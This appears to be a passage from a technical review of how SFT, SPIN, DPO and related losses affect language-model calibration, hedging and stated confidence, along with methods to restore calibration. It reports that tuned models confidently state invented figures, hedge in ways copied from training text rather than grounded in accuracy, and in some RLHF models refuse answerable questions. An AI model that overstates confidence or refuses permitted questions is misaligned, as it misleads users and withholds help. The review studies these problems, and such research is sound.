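Held-out cross-entropy, the loss on human responses that the model didn't train on, tests the policy's probabilities directly. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun et al., 2026) reports that SFT on programming questions lowered this loss from 0.338 to 0.289 for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In translation, the best SFT result for a small Llama model was 1.782, slightly below the untuned model's 1.870. But a checkpoint from a single pass of SFT had a loss of 2.647 even though its translations had improved, so SFT can improve a model's outputs while making its probabilities worse.

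Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how varied a model's responses are. They fine-tuned six models on Alpaca, a set of instructions with one demonstration each, and computed Self-BLEU, which rises from 0 to 100 as responses to a prompt share more words and phrases. SFT increased the overlap in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was Qwen3-8B on short stories, where the released model kept trying to reason step by step. The results for a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model are typical:

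| Training loss | Overlap, short stories | Quality, short stories (0–5) | Overlap, short prompts | Quality, short prompts (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 11.4 | 3.9 | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| Cross-entropy (SFT) | 22.5 | 4.8 | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| Focal loss | 16.8 | 4.7 | 29.3 | 4.1 |
| GEM | 14.3 | 4.6 | 27.7 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 12.7 | 4.6 | 21.2 | 4.0 |

SFT can make a model's responses less varied without making its calibration worse. Some of the base model's variety comes from off-task responses, and people write more alike when they follow an instruction than when they write freely. To test whether SFT narrowed the responses too much, a researcher would need several demonstrations per prompt and would compare how much they overlap with each other to how much the model's responses overlap with each other.

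### Losses that hold back the sharpening

The last three losses in the table keep more variety than SFT does, but their optimum is too spread out. GEM comes from *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), which derives it from a game that matches the demonstrations while favouring high entropy. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that it has the same gradient as a simple change to cross-entropy. For each token, sharpen the policy's probabilities with a temperature T between 0 and 1,

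π_T(y) ∝ π(y)^(1/T),

and minimise −T log π_T(y) instead of −log π(y).

GEM's sharpened probabilities are more confident than the policy's own, so its push towards the demonstrated answer weakens sooner. If the policy gives that answer 90% and T is 0.7, cross-entropy pushes the answer's score up with strength 0.10 and GEM with strength 0.04. This slows the drift towards certainty when each prompt has only one response, although the optimum for a memorised answer is still 100%.

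With a real 60/40 split, the sharpened probabilities end at 60/40, so the policy ends at π ∝ p^T. For T = 0.7, the policy puts 57% on A, slightly underconfident. Sampling from it at the same temperature would restore 60%. The original paper tested GEM on models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. With Llama-3.1-8B and repeated sampling, GEM beat cross-entropy by 5 points in chat and 8 points in code generation. It also reduced the loss of earlier abilities during tuning by 83%.

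Focal loss multiplies −log π(y) by (1 − π(y))^γ, so tokens that the policy already predicts well count for less. It isn't a proper loss, and on the 60/40 question with γ = 2, its minimum is at 54% rather than 60%. Klypa and Cherednichenko's own loss, TOFU (short for "tempered focal"), applies a focal weight to GEM's gradient. They designed it to protect both rare patterns in the demonstrations and knowledge from pretraining. With γ = 2 and T = 0.7, the average update on the 60/40 question is zero at 53%.

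TOFU's extra variety is useful for search. On MinervaMath, it raised the share of problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved at least once in several attempts from 30.9% to 38.6%, while the proportion of correct attempts stayed about the same. On the easier GSM8K, the share solved at least once rose from 81.7% to 88.0%, but the proportion of correct attempts fell from 60.1% to 46.8%. Moving that much probability away from right answers could make a model underconfident. It might help a model that was overconfident to begin with, but the experiments don't measure calibration.

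### SPIN's scores

SPIN also trains on demonstrations. When Chen and colleagues ran it for four rounds, the model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. Training for another epoch (one full pass through the data) of SFT instead lowered the original score to 57.23. More than three-quarters of SPIN's gain came from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions.

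These scores measure accuracy, not calibration. The TruthfulQA score is the share of probability on the listed answers that a model gives to the true ones, which is the linear score again rather than plain accuracy. If a model put 60% on the true answers to every question, sharpening that to 98% would raise its score by 38 points without teaching it anything.

### Human responses less likely than the model's own

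*Triplets Better Than Pairs* is one of the few papers to report the probabilities SPIN produces. In the second round of a rerun, the demonstrations had higher rewards than the policy's earlier samples but lower log-likelihoods. In nearly half the pairs, the response with the higher reward was less likely.

SPIN's loss allows this because the reward is a log ratio. If a demonstration starts 10 nats less likely than a sample and gains 3 nats relative to it, the demonstration earns the higher reward but is still 7 nats less likely. The comparison therefore doesn't show that SPIN caused the gap. It also covers only the second round, so we can't tell from it whether the gap grew later.

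The gap shows a mismatch and is consistent with overconfidence, but it can't establish it. If a policy matched the target distribution, human responses and its own samples would have the same average log-likelihood. On the 60/40 question, a policy that gives A 90% averages −0.98 on human answers and −0.33 on its own, so overconfidence produces a gap in the reported direction. But a policy that gives A only 40% also produces one, averaging −0.75 on human answers and −0.67 on its own, even though its spread is as wide as the target's. A policy that gives A 50% has no gap, although it is miscalibrated. Length can also create a gap, since a longer response has more tokens to lower its total log-likelihood.

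The paper's remedy, T-SPIN, makes two changes. It adds a third response y₀ from the initial policy, which the loss ranks below the latest policy's sample y′, and it drops the reference model from the reward. With ℓ the logistic loss, the new loss is

ℓ(α log[π(y)/π(y′)]) + b × ℓ(α log[π(y′)/π(y₀)]),

where y is the demonstration, α = 1 and b = 0.1 after the first round. Higher reward now means higher likelihood, and demonstrations became more likely than samples.

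But without the reference model, training the classifier no longer gives the policy the right probabilities. The first term has its minimum at π ∝ (p/π_t)^(1/α), where π_t is the policy that produced y′. With α = 1, the policy learns the density ratio p/π_t instead of the target distribution p, so even a perfectly calibrated policy would lose its calibration in an exact round. On the 60/40 question, a policy that starts at 50% reaches 60% after the first exact round. In the second round, human and sampled answers have the same split, so the first term has its minimum at 50%, and the small second term moves the minimum only to 51%.

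As with SPIN, in practice training stops well short of these minima. T-SPIN's average score on ten benchmarks rose from 38.56 to 43.47 over five rounds on 50,000 demonstrations. SPIN's average peaked at 41.14, below the 42.01 that SFT reached with four times as many demonstrations. SFT improved on the starting model here but not in Chen and colleagues' experiment, so whether SPIN outperforms SFT depends on the tests and the training setup.

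### Choosing the demonstration from all possible responses

In *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models*, Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025) replace the two-way classification with a choice among all possible responses. They argue that SFT raises the probability of "9.9 is bigger than 9.11" without ensuring that the probability of the opposite answer is low. A partly trained model may well leave the wrong answer too likely, though this problem disappears at the optimum because the probabilities must add up to 1.

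The main version of their loss is

−log π(y) + τ log Σ π(y′)^(1/τ),

with the sum running over every possible response. If τ = 1, the sum is 1 and the loss is ordinary SFT. For any other τ, this is GEM's formula applied to whole responses instead of tokens, so the optimum is π ∝ p^τ. The policy would give A 57% at τ = 0.7 and 69% at τ = 2.

The sum over all possible texts can't be computed, so Guo and colleagues estimate it from samples the base model generates when prompted to be unhelpful. They weight each sample by the inverse of its probability under that prompted model. DFT2, a version that needs less computation, drops the weights and divides log-likelihoods by length. For one-token answers and unlimited samples, its optimum is π ∝ (p/m)^τ, where m is the distribution of the samples. Like T-SPIN, DFT2 learns a density ratio without the probabilities needed to turn that ratio into a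 forecast.

| Training on the same demonstrations | Average of seven benchmarks | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 61.79 | 49.72 |
| SPIN | 57.80 | 23.11 |
| Discriminative fine-tuning | 62.84 | 51.20 |
| DFT2 | 62.56 | 51.20 |

Training started from a pretrained Mistral-7B, which put SPIN at a disadvantage because it was designed to start from a model that had already had SFT. Nearly all of SPIN's deficit came from the instruction-following test. During discriminative fine-tuning, the log-likelihood of demonstrations changed much as it did under SFT, while that of the generated responses fell. These log-likelihoods come from training examples, so they don't show whether the probabilities on new questions improved.

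### Matching features instead of tokens

SFT trains the model to continue human text, but in use the model continues its own text, so early errors can compound. Jelassi and colleagues address this with energy-based fine-tuning. The model generates several eight-token continuations, and a frozen copy of it converts each one into a feature vector. Training rewards a continuation for resembling the human one and penalizes it for resembling the model's other samples.

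The underlying loss is the squared distance between the average features of the policy's text and those of human text. It is strictly proper if no two distributions have the same average features. With one feature per answer, the loss on the 60/40 question is 2(q − 0.6)², where q is the policy's probability of A, so it is lowest at q = 0.6.

| Training | Held-out cross-entropy, coding | Coding accuracy | Held-out cross-entropy, translation |
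|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.338 | 48.4% | 1.870 |
| SFT | 0.289 | 48.3% | 1.782 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 0.207 | 54.8% | 1.670 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.774 | 53.5% | 2.454 |

Energy-based fine-tuning reached a lower cross-entropy than SFT, even though SFT trains on cross-entropy directly. Adding a small cross-entropy term to the energy-based loss helped, but the cross-entropy on coding was about 0.25 even without it. Reinforcement learning, with unit tests or a translation score as the reward, made the model's probabilities for human-written text much worse.

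*Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, describes the result as an improvement in calibration. Held-out cross-entropy is better evidence for this than benchmark accuracy because it is a strictly proper score. But it also falls when a model learns more about the subject, and the main results don't include a comparison of confidence with accuracy.

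The reward in the experiments also differs from the one in the proof, so the guarantee of properness doesn't carry over to it. It rescales the features by their variation across samples and then normalises the comparison with the human text. In the one-token case with many samples, the average reward for answer y becomes 2p(y) − 2, which is highest for A whatever the policy's probabilities. This is another linear score, and the policy that maximises it always answers A. Without the normalisation, the reward would be 2p(y)/π(y) − 2, which is zero for both answers when the policy matches the target. Real features are far richer and the samples few, so this simple case doesn't show what happens in practice.

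### The missing experiment

A direct test of SPIN would train three copies of the same SFT model on the same demonstrations. The first would get more SFT, the second SPIN at β = 0.1, and the third Wang and colleagues' unpaired loss at β = 1. The experimenters would draw the right answers at random with a known split, such as 60/40, so that the wording could not reveal them. Giving some prompts ten independent responses and others only one would help separate the effect of the loss from memorisation.

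After each round, they would sample 50 responses to each question in a new set and record semantic confidence, accuracy and held-out cross-entropy. They would repeat the runs at several learning rates, since SPIN's stopping point depends on how far training gets. If the theory describes real training, SPIN's confidence should pass 60% and keep rising within a round at β = 0.1, but settle near 60% at β = 1. If all three copies became equally overconfident on prompts with one response and stayed calibrated on prompts with ten, the shortage of responses would matter more than the choice of loss.

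## Do tuned models still say when they are unsure?

Tuned models rarely express doubt unprompted, and their wording does not reliably indicate which of their answers are wrong. Tuning can also add expressions of doubt, as SPIN did, but a model can copy these from the style of its training text without learning how reliable its answers are.

### The same doubt in spread or in words

Two policies can match their target distributions perfectly and still express doubt differently, because the people who wrote the target text expressed it differently. The table applies this to the 60/40 question.

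| Writers | Policy's replies at the optimum | Semantic confidence | Replies that hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the right answer | "A" 60% of the time, "B" 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Know only the odds and say so | Always "Probably A" | 100% | 100% |
| Know only the odds but don't say so | Always "A" | 100% | 0% |

In all three cases, A is right 60% of the time. The policy that always replies "Probably A" expresses doubt every time, but it would score as 40 points overconfident on a test of semantic confidence.

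Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared base and instruction-tuned models on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Instruction tuning worsened the calibration of token probabilities and of agreement between repeated samples, but improved the calibration of confidence that the models expressed in words or as a number. Token probabilities were still the best calibrated of the four measures overall, and stated numbers were the worst.

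Expressions of confidence are also imprecise. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers what range of probabilities each one conveyed, and the average range in English spanned 23 percentage points. Japanese speakers read expressions of high certainty as weaker than speakers of the other languages did, so a model that hedges well in one language may mislead readers in another.

### SPIN's disclaimers

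Chen and colleagues print several replies from before and after self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), including answers to a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The starting model gave exact figures: 55% by car, 23% by public transport, 12% by bike and 10% on foot. The target reply mentions having no access to current data, then names buses as historically the most popular choice. After one round of SPIN, the model also mentioned lacking the latest statistics, and it named public transport as the most popular choice without giving percentages.

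The model may have learned to recognize that it lacks the figures. SPIN contrasts the model's own made-up claims with replies that avoid them, which could teach it not to make claims it can't support. But it may only have learned that target replies to questions like this contain disclaimers. The example doesn't show which it learned, because the two original replies appear as a training pair, so the model had probably trained on that same disclaimer.

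A second example supports the explanation from style. The question asks how economic growth in Horsham, an English town, compares with that of nearby towns. The target reply says only that it lacks the latest data and suggests where to look. After three rounds, the model began with a similar disclaimer, then cited a 2019 report by the accounting firm PwC and gave projected growth of 2.3% a year for Horsham and 2.8% for south-east England. This isn't strictly a contradiction, since a model can lack recent data and still know an old report, but the model copied the target reply's disclaimer and then gave figures, which the target reply did not.

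SPIN's loss has no term that would favour real self-knowledge over a copied phrase. A disclaimer raises the classifier's score if it is more common in target replies than in the model's own, whether or not the model knows the answer. Let h(x) be the share of target replies to prompt x that express doubt. If the policy matches the target distribution exactly, then

probability that the policy hedges on x = h(x).

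The policy's accuracy doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose the writers are doctors who admit ignorance in 30% of their replies about tax law and never hedge about medicine. The optimal policy would do the same, even if it were right on 95% of the tax questions and 60% of the medical ones. Cross-entropy has the same optimum, so this problem isn't specific to classifier-style losses. In SPIN's case, the writer was another language model, whose disclaimers described its own access to data.

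A small β can exaggerate the copied style, just as it exaggerates differences between answers. Suppose 20% of the target replies to some type of question contain a disclaimer, and 10% of the model's do. One exact SPIN round at β = 0.1 would raise the model's rate to 99.7%. Real runs stop far short of this, but the calculation shows how training could make a model hedge too much even when the target hedges only occasionally.

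*Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) suggests that when models express certainty or uncertainty, they may be mimicking their training text instead of reporting real uncertainty. It found that in a popular pretraining dataset, expressions of uncertainty tend to occur in answers on question-and-answer websites, and expressions of certainty in questions. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) also reports that such expressions are more common in some domains of training text than in others.

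Copied hedges can still be informative if the same questions are hard for the writers and the model. A useful test would be to take questions of one type, on which the writers hedge equally often, and check whether the model hedges more on those it tends to get wrong. If it hedged just as often on those it tends to get right, it would have learned only how often to hedge on that type of question.

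### Fewer errors admitted after DPO

Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026), in *Forward versus Backward*, tested whether a model recognises its own mistakes. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and generated training data from 2,000 problems in GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. They sampled up to five solutions per problem to obtain both right and wrong ones, then trained two versions of the model with DPO at β = 0.1:

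- The forward version learned to prefer correct worked solutions to incorrect ones.
- The backward version saw a problem with a proposed answer and learned to prefer a check that ended in the right verdict, PASS or FAIL.

In the test, each model solved a problem and then checked its own answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 83.1% | 67.8% | 13.4% |
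| Forward DPO | 86.6% | 44.7% | 10.2% |
| Backward DPO | 83.6% | 46.3% | 4.3% |

Both trained versions flagged a smaller share of their own errors, including the one trained specifically on checking answers. The original model flagged 40 of 59 errors (68%), compared with 21 of 47 (45%) after forward training and 19 of 41 (46%) after backward training. The samples were small, with 350 test problems for the first two models and 250 for the third. Each drop has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the rate fell, but not by how much.

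Nikazad and Ramanujan offer three explanations. DPO trains a model to favour some outputs over others, which may reduce variety and raise confidence. The pairs also mark preferred responses as correct, and the model may extend this confidence to new problems where it should be less confident. Finally, they sampled the checks at a low temperature, which makes the most likely verdict more common and could amplify the effect.

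The models also became less likely to output FAIL for any answer, right or wrong. Signal-detection theory separates this overall tendency from the ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, which is measured by a statistic called d′. Based on the rates in the table, d′ is about 1.6 both before training and after backward training. The backward version therefore seems to detect errors as well as before, but to need stronger evidence to output FAIL. If most of the proposed answers in its training data were right, PASS would usually have been the preferred verdict, which could explain the shift.

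After forward training, d′ falls to about 1.1. That suggests a real loss of ability, although the comparison isn't quite fair because forward training removed some of the model's errors, and those that remained may have been harder to detect.

### Judges and reward models that penalise doubt

If judges dislike hedged answers, preference tuning will remove hedges, no matter how accurately it predicts the judges' choices. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for such a bias in models and datasets that are now several years old. Base and instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3 expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, while the version trained with RLHF expressed certainty more often.

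They then used an open reward model to score differently phrased answers to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored highest, averaging 4.03, followed by emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's…" at 0.82. Hedged answers scored lowest, at −1.86.

The human judgements behind that reward model showed a much weaker bias. In four preference datasets, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Emphatic wording was also slightly more common in rejected texts, so annotators did not favour stated certainty. They may have rejected hedged texts partly because those texts were more often wrong. When Zhou, Hwang and colleagues prompted models to express their confidence, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of the emphatic ones.

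DPO can turn judges' slight preference against hedging into a large drop in how often a model hedges. Suppose the reference model gives "A" and "Probably A" equally often, and 55% of judges prefer the plain version. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy hedges in only 12% of its replies. The judges' preference has nothing to do with whether A is right, so the policy hedges less on easy and hard questions alike.

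In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether stated confidence alone changes the reward a response receives. They made two versions of each response, one with a random confidence score from 0 to 3 and one with a random score from 7 to 10. The reward model consistently gave the more confident version a higher reward, even for responses that people had rejected. A DPO-trained model did the same when its log density ratios served as rewards.

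This bias seems to carry over into tuned models' stated confidence. Leng and colleagues gave models a test of common-sense questions and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings varied widely before preference tuning and clustered near the top afterwards, whether the model was trained with reinforcement learning or DPO.

They found smaller calibration changes with DPO. They compared versions of Mistral-7B before and after DPO on six datasets, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The ECE of stated confidence rose in six of the twelve comparisons and fell in the other six, never by more than about 0.04. One reason is that confidence had little room to rise. If the models were overconfident at every level, their average stated confidence equals the sum of accuracy and ECE, and that sum was at least 90% on every dataset even before DPO. Stated confidence also held little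 information for DPO to destroy, since it barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.63 both before and after DPO.

### Grading that rewards a guess

Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which discourages a model from saying it even without a bias against hedging. If a right answer is worth one point, then on average answering A to the 60/40 question scores 0.6 points, and a random guess at someone's birthday scores 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the possible answers.

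They reviewed ten popular benchmarks, and nine use such grading, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs). The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates replies from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower under its rubric than an answer with invented facts. They argue that a separate hallucination test can't do much while the main benchmarks still reward guesses.

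They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds t. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point, and answering A to the 60/40 question gains 0.2 points on average. At 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering A loses three points on average and "I don't know" is the better reply. Training can use the same idea. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without badly harming performance, particularly in larger models.

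The argument explains a lack of abstentions better than a lack of hedges. A grader that checks only the answer gives "Probably A" the same mark as "A", so it doesn't penalize the word "probably". This kind of grading also affects behaviour only to the extent that developers use the scores to train or select models.

### How often current models hedge

In the preregistered study *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured the doubt that models express without being asked. They gave 142 factual questions to five tuned open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. Each question had a complete version and one with its subject removed. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Without the subject, the models could only guess who was meant or ask.

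The tuned models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. A model that only maximized its score under the usual grading would have guessed every time, so that incentive doesn't fully determine what tuned models do. But they answered the other two-thirds, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions began by stating an assumption or mentioning the missing information.

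Across both versions, 24.7% of wrong answers contained a hedge, compared with 11.1% of right ones. Hedging therefore predicted errors, but only weakly (AUROC 0.56). Answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for answers without one. Wrong answers contained a hedge only slightly more often when the question was incomplete (27.3%) than when it was complete (22.3%), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

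These figures probably understate how often the models expressed doubt. The raters counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but classed "likely" with plain statements. The models were also told to answer concisely, which may have led them to leave out qualifications. The study didn't include base models, so it can't show whether tuning made hedging less informative.

Tuned models can also express too much doubt. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) cites evidence that models trained with RLHF tend to refuse questions they could answer, yet confidently answer questions that have no answer. Making such a model more cautious overall would lead it to refuse even more questions it could answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that hedging on every reply gives users no useful signal.

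Overconfident wording may do more lasting harm than excessive hedging. In a trivia game that Zhou, Hwang and colleagues ran, participants decided whether to rely on an AI's answer or look it up, judging mainly by its wording. They relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, as often as on emphatic ones, so they took an answer without a hedge as confident. In two versions of the game, each with 25 participants, the AI's wording was misleading on five of the first 20 questions and reliable afterwards. Participants who had seen hedges on right answers were 98% accurate in the later rounds, compared with 86% for those who had seen confident wrong answers.

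## What restores calibration, and what does it cost?

Several methods of restoring calibration work well on questions like those in their training data, but all of them are less reliable on unfamiliar questions. Temperature scaling, which requires the least computation, rescales a tuned model's probabilities without changing its answers. Further training with cross-entropy can also restore calibration, sometimes with a small gain in accuracy. Another method trains the model to state its confidence as a number alongside its answer, and that number can be calibrated even if the model always gives the same answer to a question.

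### One temperature for every question

Temperature scaling divides the model's scores for the possible answers by one number, T, before the softmax converts them into probabilities. With two answers, this divides the log-odds by T. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, but the most likely answer stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on questions with known answers.

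A single temperature can undo uniform sharpening. With a reference that gives both answers equal probability, well-informed judges and β = 0.1, the best DPO policy raises the odds on every question to the tenth power, so 60% becomes 98.3%. Setting the temperature T to 10 brings a 60/40 question back to 60% and a 70/30 question back to 70%. If the reference was already calibrated, DPO raises the odds to the eleventh power, and T = 11 restores the original odds.

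A single temperature may not fix errors that vary by question. If tuning pushed the 60/40 questions to 98.3% but left a second type at a correct 90%, T = 10 would repair the first type but cut the second to 55%. No other value works for both, because dividing all the log-odds by one number keeps them in the same order, so the policy would still be more confident on the questions it gets wrong more often.

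The best temperature also depends on the mix of questions. B is always right on one of the two question types that gave DPO identical preference data, and right 60% of the time on the other. If the two types are equally common, a policy that gives B a probability of 98.3% on both is right 80% of the time. A temperature of about 2.9 lowers its confidence to 80%, which makes ECE zero on this mix. On a test that contains only the second type, the same temperature leaves the policy 20 points overconfident.

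In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that temperatures do transfer badly. They tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, all trained with RLHF or DPO, on multiple-choice exam questions. They fitted T once on similar exam questions and once on Alpaca, the set of general instructions. The table gives ECE on the exam questions, and its last two columns are for the paper's own method.

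| Model | Before repair | T fitted on exam questions | T fitted on Alpaca | Bilevel method, trained on Alpaca | Its change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.105 | −2.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.038 | +0.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.088 | −0.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.082 | −8.2 |

For the Llama model, the best temperature was 2.18 on the exam questions and 0.53 on Alpaca. The Alpaca temperature sharpened probabilities that were already too sharp for the exam.

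### Adjusting the temperature during training

The bilevel method of Jin and colleagues solves two nested problems. The inner one fine-tunes the model with cross-entropy. The outer one adjusts a separate multiplier and offset for each token in the vocabulary, rather than a single temperature, to make the model's predictions on held-out questions as spread out as possible. The outer problem doesn't need correct answers, which should make it less likely to overfit one dataset.

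Spreading out an overconfident model's predictions improves its calibration at first, but entropy doesn't indicate when to stop, so cross-entropy has to. If the network were flexible enough to reach the exact minimum of the inner problem, its adjusted probabilities would equal the target distribution whatever the multipliers were, and the outer problem would have nothing left to change. The entropy objective therefore matters only because real training falls short of that minimum. In practice, Jin and colleagues reintroduced correct answers when they chose the learning rates, keeping the run with the lowest ECE among those that retained at least 80% of the original accuracy.

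When trained on Alpaca, the method beat temperature scaling on three of the four models, but the results for two of them, Mistral and Llama, are unstable. Over three random seeds, ECE averaged 0.149 for Mistral (standard deviation 0.121) and 0.110 for Llama (standard deviation 0.085). The separate adjustments for each token produced most of Mistral's improvement, but they also caused its loss of accuracy. With a single shared multiplier and offset instead, ECE was 0.314 and accuracy stayed at 59.9%.

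The method is less useful when suitable labelled questions are available. When trained on exam questions, it raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.5 points, but temperature scaling gave a lower ECE on every model. Temperature scaling also takes less than a minute, while the method takes about two hours on one A100 GPU.

In a free-text test, Jin and colleagues trained models on PopQA and measured their semantic confidence on TriviaQA, with 20 samples for each of 300 questions. Average ECE fell from 0.085 to 0.067. All the improvement came from three models, while OLMo's ECE barely changed.

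### Changing the preference loss

A developer who controls preference tuning can add a cross-entropy term on human responses to the DPO loss. Suppose each pair for the 60/40 question comes with one response from the target distribution, with an even reference and β = 0.1. The optimum then depends on the weight of that term.

| Weight of cross-entropy | Probability of A at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.3% |
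| 0.01 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 68% |
| 1 | 61% |

A moderate weight on the cross-entropy term is enough because DPO's push is weak when β is small. At the start of training, DPO pushes the log-odds of A with a strength of 0.01, while cross-entropy pulls back with a strength of 0.3 once the policy gives A a probability of 90%. A small cross-entropy term similarly helped energy-based fine-tuning.

The benefit of adding a cross-entropy term depends on which responses it uses. If it uses the preferred responses, and judges who know only the odds always choose A, it also trains the policy to answer A every time. If each prompt has only one response, both terms reward memorising it. Cross-entropy also works against preference tuning that was meant to depart from human text, because it pulls the policy back towards the writers' misconceptions.

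Raising β limits the sharpening, but the policy then learns less from the judges. From an even reference, a reply that 90% of judges prefer gets a probability of 90% at β = 1 and only 61% at β = 5. If the reference is calibrated on the 60/40 question, no finite β keeps the policy calibrated. Changing the shape of the loss doesn't solve this either. Bregman preference optimisation has the same optimum as DPO, and in proximalized preference optimisation the trainer's settings determine the final confidence.

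### Fine-tuning the finished model

Often only the final, preference-tuned model is public. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) propose calibration-aware fine-tuning for this case in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. They attribute the overconfidence to "preference collapse", in which the model's tendency to strongly favour one response in a pair carries over to the options in a multiple-choice question. They train the model on the letters of the correct answers, with ordinary cross-entropy, for five passes over 3,000 exam questions. They left out an extra penalty on ECE because it made little difference at this stage.

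| Model | ECE before | ECE with temperature scaling | ECE after fine-tuning | Accuracy before | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43.4% | 44.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63.3% | 65.1% |

ECE also fell to between 0.023 and 0.069 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions outside the training data. Fine-tuning did not lower preference scores much. When GPT-4 compared replies from the fine-tuned and original models, the fine-tuned ones won 46% to 62% of the time.

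Fine-tuning's advantage over temperature scaling in the table depends partly on how ECE is computed. With ten confidence bins, OLMo's ECE on ARC-Challenge was 0.023 after fine-tuning and 0.116 after temperature scaling. With 14 bins, fine-tuning did worse, at 0.057 compared with 0.027.

Calibration-aware fine-tuning did much worse in a later test by Jin and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the earlier paper. They used it as a baseline on the same four models, and ECE was at least 0.17 on every model after training on Alpaca and about 0.24 after training on exam questions. Their version included a calibration penalty and used a learning rate 20 times as high, though with larger batches. They also measured a different ECE for the untreated models (0.335 for Mistral, compared with 0.201 in the earlier paper). It is therefore unclear which change made the results worse, but five passes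 of cross-entropy on a small dataset don't reliably restore calibration.

### When does calibration cost accuracy?

Xiao and colleagues offer a theory of when a model can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. The threshold is a*, the accuracy of the most accurate model that has an ECE of zero. They call models below a* "calibratable" because they can reach zero ECE with no loss of accuracy, while "non-calibratable" models, those above a*, have to give up some. They also prove that for any accuracy a, some model with that accuracy has an ECE of at most 2 × |a* − a|, although a badly trained model can have a much higher ECE.

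The theory doesn't give a value for a*, which Xiao and colleagues leave as an open problem that depends on the architecture and training algorithm. Accuracy and calibration also don't seem to have to conflict when calibration is measured on confidence in the chosen answer. A developer could keep every answer a model gives, group the answers by confidence, and set each group's confidence to the share of its answers that are right. Accuracy would stay the same. Temperature scaling, which also leaves accuracy unchanged, shows that much of this correction is possible in practice. The conflict therefore seems to come from the limits of training.

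Their second experiment is an example of such a training conflict. They trained the models to predict the text of each question as well as its answer, which raised accuracy on new exam questions to 83–91%. The gains on ARC-Challenge were much smaller. To limit overconfidence, they grouped questions by the model's confidence and added a penalty that pushes confidence towards the accuracy in each group.

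At the recommended weight, the penalty lowered the accuracy of Llama, OLMo and Mistral by 3 to 8 points and left their ECE almost unchanged. It cut Vicuna's ECE from 0.122 to 0.047, but accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. With the penalty as the only objective, ECE was close to zero and accuracy was between 23% and 28%, about the same as guessing among four options. A penalty on calibration error alone does not favor an informative model over one that always gives 25% confidence.

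### A Brier reward for stated confidence

A proper scoring rule rewards informative forecasts as well as calibrated ones. In their 2025 paper, Damani and colleagues build one into reinforcement learning. The model reasons, answers and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared distance between q and that outcome. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is

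p² − (q − p)².

The average score is highest when the model chooses the answer with the highest p and states its confidence as q = p. On the 60/40 question, answering A with 60% confidence scores 0.36 on average. Answering A with 100% confidence scores 0.20, and answering B with 40% confidence scores 0.16.

The best policy therefore answers A every time and says it is 60% sure, so it would still count as overconfident on a test of semantic confidence. With this repair, the model states its uncertainty in words instead of expressing it through the spread of its answers. This helps users who see the number, but it doesn't restore the original distribution of answers.

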